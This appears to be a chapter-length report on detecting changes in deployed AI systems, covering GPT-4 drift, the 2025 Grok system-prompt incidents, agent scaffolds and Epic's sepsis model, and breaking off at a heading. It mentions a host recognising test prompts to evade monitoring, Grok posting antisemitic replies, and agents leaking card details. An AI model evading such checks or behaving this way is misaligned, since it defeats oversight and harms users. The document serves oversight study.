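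Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the first version of the study in their essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, which distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do in response to a particular prompt. That version penalised code for the extra text without checking whether the code was correct, and it tested the models only on prime numbers. When they added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so neither could tell primes from composites.

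The revised study used equal numbers of primes and composites and still found a large fall in accuracy. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only numbers with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about four-fifths of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March model could have easily identified many of these as composite. The June model had also stopped writing out its reasoning, even when asked to, and its average answer length fell from 638 characters to four.

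The critics had good grounds for rejecting the claim that GPT-4 had lost ability. But a product that ran the code automatically still broke, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes cause real problems. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

Formatting can also mislead a statistical test. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing flagged one company's Mistral model in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. The test compares texts position by position, so one missing character shifts all the rest. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials. Even without formatting differences, the measured distance between two versions of a model is only a moderate guide to how much their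 accuracy differs. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of a model on programming problems, distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

### Using the tests as monitoring evidence

An hourly check of the rented model would cost the housing supplier a few dollars a year at most. If a check raised an alarm, the supplier would have reason to ask the host what had changed and to send its 500 legal questions through the live product again. These checks would be one way to follow NIST's advice on monitoring third-party resources. On their own, they would not satisfy Article 72 of the AI Act, because a system can stop complying even if its model hasn't changed.

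The supplier would have to set the threshold carefully, because a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. In their study of live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This threshold avoids most false alarms but may miss small changes.

The city is in a weaker position because it uses the supplier's finished product and probably can't set the temperature or request probabilities. It could save the product's answers to fixed questions and compare them with later ones. But new regulations should change some of those answers, and even a new date in the system prompt might change the wording. The city would learn more by having someone check the answers against current rules.

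All of these tests can miss rare faults. In August 2025, Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of the requests made to one of its models, so a batch of 200 test requests would have contained only one or two misrouted ones. A test that uses a one-letter prompt also can't detect a fault that appears only in long conversations or when the assistant searches an outdated index.

Hosts can also obstruct the tests. A dishonest host could recognise a test prompt such as the letter "x" as easily as a benchmark question. Other obstacles may be unintended. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks there impossible.

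An alarm doesn't identify the cause, which could be new weights, a new engine or a new system prompt. Pape and colleagues could attribute differences to the engine only because they ran the models on their own machines, and they left out managed platforms because these add hidden components. Cai and colleagues suggest hardware that can certify which model and software are running. In their test, it reduced the output of a busy server by less than 3%, but a customer can't use it unless the host installs it. The host could also run the one-letter check on its own servers and compare each alarm with a record of that day's changes.

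## New instructions and tools around the same model

xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to anyone who tags it in a post on the social network X. Twice in 2025, a change to its instructions produced replies so strange or offensive that users noticed within hours. Engineers can also change a system by giving the model better tools or a better scaffold. This usually makes the product more capable, so users have little reason to complain.

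### Grok in May and July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the Grok bot's system prompt. xAI later called this an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of racial persecution, in answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Users posted examples, and CNBC reproduced the behaviour. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone then deleted many of the replies and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

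In its eventual statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from editing them without review. It also promised a team working around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. The edit was at least the second of its kind that year. In February, users had discovered an instruction that stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction.

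The July fault came from code that runs before the model receives a post. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to this code began adding a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot the next afternoon, after the update had been live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. Engineers tested the instructions and blamed three lines that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, Grok tended to echo extremist posts instead of refusing to respond to them.

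xAI stated that it observed the replies on the morning of 8 July. But the Grok account wrote that day that xAI had acted "since being made aware of the content", and thanked X's millions of users for helping it to identify problems quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports. So the staff may have learned of the fault from users. Even on xAI's own account, the bot kept running for at least three hours after somebody at the company had seen the replies. xAI had promised its monitoring team less than two months earlier.

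xAI deleted the old instructions, tested the repaired bot on simulations of the threads that had triggered the problem, and said it would publish the new prompt. The company hosts these prompts in a public repository, but the repository was an incomplete record of Grok's instructions. Willison pointed out that the line about offending the politically correct does not appear in the published history, and that xAI was updating the files by hand.

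The repository did record a similar instruction. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, report that xAI deleted the line on 9 July and added a milder version on 12 July. On 15 July it added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. An outsider who checked the repository every day would have seen all these edits but not the old instructions that xAI blamed.

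### What benchmarks and live sampling would have shown

A benchmark of the underlying model would have missed both faults, because it bypasses the bot's instructions and xAI attributed neither fault to the model's weights. The company said that the July update was independent of the language model and that no other service using Grok was affected.

Not everyone accepted that explanation for July. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. An expert interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. Musk had also announced on 4 July that Grok had improved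 significantly, so the model itself may have changed that week.

Both explanations could be partly right. Training may have left the model with a tendency to imitate extremists that appeared only under instructions to match the tone of a post. In that case, its results on a benchmark of ordinary questions would still have looked normal, and an evaluator would have needed those instructions to expose the problem.

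Sampling live replies would probably have caught both faults quickly. In May, xAI could have compared the number of replies containing the word "genocide" with the previous day's, without knowing the correct answer to any question. In July, a reviewer could have read a random sample. If 1% of replies were hateful, a sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one. xAI was also lucky that the bot's replies were public. The housing assistant's answers are private, so far fewer people would see a similar fault there.

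Outsiders have used repeated sampling to detect much less obvious changes. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific argument about ethnicity and migration from 0 to 100. Around the start of November 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. About a week later they averaged 71 and hardly varied. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times, so anyone monitoring only the API would have seen no change. Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts on 7 November, but xAI published no documentation of one. Scarso and colleagues tested the website by hand and could not confirm that it ran the same weights as the API.

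*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a change in behavior that the published system prompt did not explain. The researchers asked chatbots every day for 30 days to score the long-run effects of US presidents' actions. On five days between 15 and 21 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral scores. The share of actions it rated as having no material effect, normally 2.5% or less, rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at another. Its comments were as long as before, and someone reading a single answer would have had no reason to suspect a change. The system prompt that Anthropic publishes had not changed since July. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, but the researchers don't know the cause.

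### One model under several scaffolds

The idea that a model can gain abilities without retraining comes in large part from 2023 estimates by Davidson and colleagues. Evaluators have since measured the effect more directly by giving one model the same tasks under different scaffolds.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used 39 tasks in which an agent receives a scientific paper's code and data and has to reproduce a result. It compared a scaffold written for this kind of task (CORE-Agent), a general open-source scaffold (OpenCode), and the model developers' own products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

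| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 100% |
| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| The developer's own | 94.9% | 92.3% |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Claude and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. Some runs used different reasoning settings, but GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% and 94.9% with the same setting. With only 39 tasks, each score is uncertain by several points or more, but not by enough to explain the gap between those two scores.

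GPT-5.4 may have done worse under CORE-Agent than under Codex CLI because it more often read its answer off an image of a chart. The logs record this in 56% of its runs under CORE-Agent and 1% under Codex CLI. Reading the chart worked well after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's shortfall to these failures.

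A model can also get the same score under two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% under both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but it solved six of the 39 tasks only under CORE-Agent and another six only under OpenCode. A supplier that switched scaffolds and checked only the total score would have missed the change, even though it would have affected any customer who relied on one of the six lost tasks.

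*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger project, found that the best scaffold often depends on the model and the task. The team ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks. Scaffolds designed for a specific benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on an older version of the reproduction tasks, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. On web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. These comparisons assume that the model stayed the same throughout, but the team found that some hosts replace the weights behind an endpoint without notice.

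Other comparisons have found a wide range of effects. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real faults in open-source software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5's score on a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, as 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. It also cites differences of nearly 48 points for a single model in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study by Starace that compared three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a test that requires web search and reasoning. One model's score varied by 28 points across scaffolds. Starace registered the plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the most striking comparisons.

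Improving the scaffold has sometimes raised scores almost as much as switching to a better model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on programming tasks depending on the scaffold, a difference of 20 points. Replacing that model with Claude Opus 4 in one of those scaffolds raised the score by 24 points.

### Evidence that scaffolds matter less

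The same survey found a spread of only about four points for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, from 73.2% to 77.6%. Stronger models may depend less on their scaffolds, or developers may now be building similar ones.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that scaffolds had a small effect. Its evaluators ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for scaffolds. These percentages make the effects look smaller than they are, because a single pass or fail depends on many other things. If about half the runs succeeded, 0.3% would correspond to a typical difference of roughly 3 percentage points between scaffolds, and 2.7% to about 8 points between models. The scaffold figure is also an average across models, so it can miss a scaffold that helps one model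 and hurts another.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that no scaffold led consistently, but one beat a simple alternative by 14 points over two runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The paper cites another benchmark on which five scaffolds differed by 4.9 points with one model, while twelve models differed by 16.8 points with one scaffold. Most of those figures come from single runs, and without repeated runs an evaluator can't tell how much of a gap of a few points is due to chance.

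Some of the largest gaps may have little to do with a scaffold's quality. In one study that *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites, a scaffold scored 19.1% when minimally connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected. This makes ability harder to measure, but a supplier could also connect a model incompletely to its own product, and the model would then perform as badly as if it were much less capable.

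### The effect of larger budgets

A system can also change because someone lets it use more computing resources. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests, models set to reason more did the same or worse in 21 of 36 comparisons. More powerful hardware can also make a difference, since an agent that writes and runs programs needs memory and time. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

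Changing the scaffold often affects token use more than scores. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a case where the lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens. A supplier might therefore notice an unexpected scaffold change in its bill before it notices one in a benchmark.

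### Gains that earlier scores did not record

Grok's outputs became visibly worse when its instructions changed, but a better scaffold can make a system more capable without producing any output that looks wrong. Suppose a firm tested GPT-5.4 under CORE-Agent, recorded a score of 51%, and later switched to Codex CLI. Its agent could now complete nearly all of the tasks, but the firm's records would still list the same model and the old score. Sampling might reveal that the agent was succeeding more often, if somebody graded the tasks. A log of scaffold versions would record the switch immediately, but not its effect on performance.

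This matters most when the new ability is dangerous. A firm that sells a coding agent has good reason to welcome an update that makes it better at finding software faults, and may not check whether the agent has also become better at exploiting them. The EU's Code of Practice treats new tools as a possible reason to reassess a model, but the model's developer has to know that another firm has added them.

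A higher score doesn't always mean greater ability, either. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold for a customer-service benchmark contained examples from that benchmark, which amounted to leaking answers. Automated log analysis revealed the problem after they had paid for the runs, and they discarded the results.

An accuracy score may also miss a new way of causing harm. An agent with access to a payment tool can book a flight on the wrong credit card, as some did in these tests. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks for web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. Someone has to read the logs to tell these failures apart.

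### How large a safety margin would have to be

Developers can reply that they already test with strong scaffolds and leave a safety margin. This is reasonable, but the margin depends heavily on which scaffold they choose.

An evaluator who tests with just one scaffold may need a very large margin. In the comparisons above, the gap between the weakest and strongest scaffold for one model ranges from about 4 points to nearly 48. A 10-point margin would have been too small for most of them, while a 20-point margin would have covered most, but not GPT-5.4 on the reproduction tasks or the worst case on GAIA. An evaluator with a decent scaffold would usually need a smaller margin, because these gaps are between extremes and researchers are more likely to publicise large ones. But an evaluator could easily have chosen CORE-Agent for GPT-5.4, since it was a specialised scaffold that worked perfectly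 with one leading model.

Testing each model under several scaffolds and keeping the best score would make a smaller margin defensible, but it could still miss some of the model's ability. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89.7% of the tasks with its best single scaffold, but it could solve every task with at least one scaffold. Someone who could try every scaffold and recognise a correct answer would gain about 10 percentage points. This is realistic for some kinds of misuse, since a hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

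A margin in percentage points is also meaningless near the top of the scale. If a model already scores 95% on a test, that test can't show how much a better scaffold would add, so the evaluator needs harder tasks.

Trying many combinations is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their runs, and skipped one model on one web-browsing benchmark because they expected that alone to cost about $20,000. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses a later version of their data, with 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and notes that many combinations are still missing because of the cost.

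The best scaffold available during a test may not stay the best for long. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the organization significantly upgraded its scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026. A developer that set its margin using an older scaffold would have to retest the same model to find out how much of the margin was left. Neither the margin nor a retest would have helped with Grok, because a margin allows for what a model might become able to do, and the old instructions changed what Grok was inclined to write.

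## A hospital warning system when the patients changed

The people an AI system assesses can change too. This happened to the Epic sepsis model, a warning system in hundreds of US hospitals, when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can cause organ failure, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early.

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight and converts the total into a probability. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.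 In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing such tools at the university's hospital, says the score is the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. The hospital alerted staff when a patient's score reached 6.

### Weak results before the pandemic

The model was already performing poorly before its patients changed. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared its scores with the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, so its sensitivity, the share of cases it identified, was 33%. It produced alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

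The study also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the illness above a random patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

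Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise.

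The model may also have been repeating what doctors already suspected. HealthITAnalytics describes another study in which the model was only about 53% accurate on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, thought some of the model's inputs might reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

A hospital could have found all of this without monitoring for drift, by comparing a few months of scores with its own diagnoses before switching the alerts on.

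### More alerts for fewer patients

After COVID-19 arrived, nurses were the first at Michigan to report a problem. They said they were getting more sepsis alerts than they could manage, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

Their reports led researchers to count the alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) applied a threshold of 6 to scores from four health systems and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

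| Daily figures for the 24 hospitals | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That helps explain why the share rose, but losing healthier patients cannot increase the number of alerts. The 410 extra alerts a day must have come from new patients or from existing patients who got worse.

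It is less certain that the extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call them spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* and say that COVID-19 had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This would be concept drift, because the virus could now easily cause a fever that would once have suggested a bacterial infection. Singh worked on both papers, but the study of 24 hospitals did not measure accuracy. Pausing the alerts could have been sensible even if they were correct, because nurses had little time to respond and many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections.

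Counting alerts would have revealed the change without anyone having to diagnose a patient, but benchmarking the model on old records would not have.

### The same error rates in a different population

Alerts can become less reliable even if illness looks exactly as it did before. Suppose a warning system raises an alert for 80% of patients who are ill (its sensitivity) and correctly raises none for 90% of those who aren't (its specificity). Its alerts are much less reliable when the illness is rare.

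| Per 1,000 patients | 10% are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with an alert | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Other patients with an alert | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |

If p is the share of patients who are ill, the general formula is

share of alerts that are correct = sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

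The model's two measured rates are the same in both columns. A hospital that retested it on the same stored records every month would get 80% and 90% each time, and a supplier that had declared those figures under Article 15 of the AI Act could say they still held. But a nurse would notice that about one alert in seven was right, compared with almost one in two before. Counting alerts could be misleading, because the fall from 170 to 114 looks like an improvement.

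An increase in sepsis alone probably can't explain why the daily share of patients with alerts more than doubled across the 24 hospitals in 2020. At Michigan before the pandemic, the model raised alerts in 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of stays without it, or 18% overall. Even if every patient had had sepsis, the share would have risen only to 33%, which is less than double. The comparison is rough because one study counted whole stays and the other counted days, but it suggests that the model's error rates also changed.

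They differ between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The calculation above would predict more reliable alerts where sepsis is more common, but only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### Epic's second version

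Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It combines many decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum, and hospitals can adjust it with data from their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold separately at each site so that the model would identify 60% of sepsis cases.

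| Range across the four health systems | Original version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerted encounters with sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but the sites still differed widely. The alert threshold that identified 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so using one site's threshold at the other would have produced far too many alerts or far too few. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth in Ohio as at Michigan, yet 20% of MetroHealth's alerted patients had sepsis, compared with 13% at Michigan. MetroHealth's percentage was higher because the model's specificity was 96% there and 83% at Michigan.

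False alarms remain common. Staff who respond to each alert by looking for sepsis within the next 12 hours have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using version 2 for real-time predictions.

### Experiments with chest X-rays

A hospital can monitor a model's accuracy, or it can monitor the model's inputs without waiting for diagnoses. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested both approaches on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. The model checked each X-ray for 14 conditions.

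The team compared four ways of monitoring it:

- accuracy, measured against labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports
- the images, which a neural network reduced to 512 numbers each
- the model's 14 outputs for each image
- the images and outputs together

The last three don't require knowing the correct answers. For each, a statistical test checked whether the numbers from two sets of X-rays differed more than chance would explain.

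COVID-19 provided a natural experiment because it brought an unusual pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs while patients with other illnesses stayed away. The team repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from another, leaving a 30-day gap between the periods. After a delay, the combined monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, even though average accuracy barely changed.

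One reason is that the accuracy figure was an average over 14 conditions. If the AUC for one of them fell by 0.07 and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.005. Scores for individual conditions were more sensitive, but also very noisy. The 14 labels also did not include COVID-19, so failing to identify it could not lower the model's score. The software that produced the labels could have become less reliable as the reports changed. But the simplest explanation is that the model may have remained about as accurate as before on the 14 conditions. In that case, there was no loss of accuracy to detect, and accuracy monitoring revealed nothing about the new disease.

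The team also created artificial drift. They drew a representative sample of X-rays, then made a second sample in which 5% to 50% of the images came from a single group, such as men or patients at one hospital. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. A monitor could therefore be much slower to detect a change affecting older patients.

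The monitor's ability to detect changes depended heavily on sample size. When the team added more men, the monitor detected the change with 4,000 images only after a 40% increase, and never detected it with 500. A small hospital might take months to produce 4,000 chest X-rays. COVID-19 was detectable with 500 images, probably because it changed them so much.

Kore and colleagues also show how a change in patients can mislead a hospital that does check its model against correct answers. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital whose patients are 90% men checks 90 men and 10 women each month. It will measure an error rate of about 11%. If its patients become 90% women, the true rate will be 19%, but a sample with the old mix will still give about 11%. Monitoring the inputs would show that the hospital needs a new sample.

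### When an alarm means harm

Later studies partly support these results, but they also show that a detectable change may be harmless.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), which involved some of the same researchers, examined the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in and around Toronto. The team's model predicted which patients would die in hospital within two weeks. When the team compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier years, their monitor of the model's outputs found no shift. A rolling 14-day window did find shifts in April 2020, during the first wave. A hospital could therefore miss a short disruption by averaging over too long a period.

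This team found clearer evidence of harm than Kore and colleagues had. Changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests made the model less accurate for several groups of patients. For those with respiratory disease, its AUC fell by 0.12. An upgrade to another test at two hospitals caused no detectable shift. A list of equipment changes would have included the upgrade but might have left out the change in doctors' ordering habits that reduced the model's accuracy.

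Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that detecting a change inside a model is different from detecting harm. They altered the numbers inside two chest X-ray models in ways that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. A monitor of those internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. They then altered X-rays in 30 ways, including blurring, rotating and darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%, but the size of the internal change did not help predict how much less accurate the models' probabilities would become. Changes in the outputs predicted this better.

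The alterations were artificial, and neither model reached the accuracy standard the team had set in advance, although two better models gave similar results in the internal test. Badea and colleagues recommend monitoring images or internal numbers to detect a change, outputs to estimate whether the change matters, and later diagnoses to measure the actual harm. An alarm about images alone should lead staff to check the scanner settings or the mix of patients, not to withdraw the model.

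Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to make alarms more selective by monitoring disagreement between predictive models. They report few false alarms for harmless shifts, including in tests on hospital data. But no such method can work for every possible shift, because of the limit that Garg and colleagues proved.

Input monitoring has also caught a change in a system in use. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to choose which chronically ill patients need more frequent calls from a nurse. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitor detected a shift in the recorded values of lactate dehydrogenase, a blood enzyme. Researchers later ran the model with and without a correction for the shift. They wrote that such a change could have affected the final score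 if it had occurred in a more influential input, which implies that this one did little harm. The monitor, rather than a user, detected this fault, which users might never have had reason to notice.

### When treatment hides a correct warning

A hospital can't always tell whether a warning was correct by waiting for the diagnosis. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the predicted illness may never occur, and the records will show a false alarm.

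Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 patients would become ill without extra treatment, and that the model flags 80 of them. Doctors treat every patient the model flags, which prevents illness in half of those 80.

| Per 1,000 patients | Without the extra treatment | As recorded after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with an alert | 80 | 40 |
| Ill patients without an alert | 20 | 20 |
| Alerts not followed by illness | 90 | 130 |
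| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 24% |

The model has not become worse, and 40 people have avoided an illness. If treatment prevented all 80 cases, the recorded sensitivity would be zero. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports the same effect in simulations. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was too low by about 40% and the share of correct alerts by about 65%, in relative terms. The paper warns that a hospital could abandon a model that was helping its patients because of such figures.

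A hospital could avoid the problem by hiding the alerts for a random selection of patients and measuring accuracy on them. But once staff rely on the alerts, hiding them could put those patients at risk. Monitoring overall outcomes is safer, but the results are harder to interpret. If deaths don't fall, the model may be inaccurate, staff may be ignoring its alerts, or there may be no effective treatment.

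Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the alerts have prevented and adding them back. In the example above, adding 40 prevented cases to the 40 recorded ones restores the true figure of 80 correct alerts out of 170. Their method worked well in simulations, but a real hospital would need a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, and researchers can't prove they have accounted for every other difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also covers only a single yes-or-no prediction per patient, while the Epic model issues a new score every 15 minutes.

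With sepsis, the error can also make the alerts look more accurate than they are. The definition in the 2026 validation requires doctors to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders for a patient who would otherwise not have met the definition, and then be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They consider it less of a concern because sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, and because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

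Using one model can also affect the accuracy of another. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation, based on intensive care data, in which acting on predictions of kidney injury and death could make existing models less accurate. A hospital that monitored each model separately could detect the decline but would have trouble finding its cause.

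### What regulators ask of manufacturers

On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, requested public comment on these measurement problems. It asked for practical ways to measure how AI-enabled devices perform in real use, including how to detect, assess and mitigate changes over time (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA said the request built on a November 2024 meeting of its digital health advisory committee.

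*FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an article in In Compliance Magazine, lists the subjects on which the agency wanted evidence, including performance metrics, sources of data after a product goes on sale, what should trigger a response, and how people interact with the AI. In 2020, a trigger based on the number of daily alerts could have warned hospitals within weeks, while one based on accuracy would have required them to establish first which patients had bacterial sepsis.

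The request, which closed for comments on 1 December 2025, did not require manufacturers to do anything new. Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, describe it as a chance for companies to influence future requirements, and note that earlier draft guidance had already set out expectations for monitoring throughout a product's life. In the EU, makers of medical devices can combine the AI Act's monitoring with the monitoring that device law already requires.

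Subasri and colleagues found that retraining their model after each detected shift in its patients worked better during the pandemic than leaving it unchanged. But they point out that current rules don't clearly define which parts of such a system may change after authorisation.

Researchers have since tried to measure some of what the FDA asked about. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform at two British hospital trusts, using past chest X-rays and two commercial AI products. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform. Over ten sessions in three months, the platform tracked the images, the products' outputs, and how often staff accepted the AI's findings. Acceptance stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers interpret the rise as a possible sign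 of automation bias, but it could also mean that staff had learned that the AI was usually right. The platform did not have the correct diagnoses needed to tell which. It also kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers collected one trust's data too late, so they could report on images and outputs only at the other.

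## The agent incidents of 2026 and who discovered them

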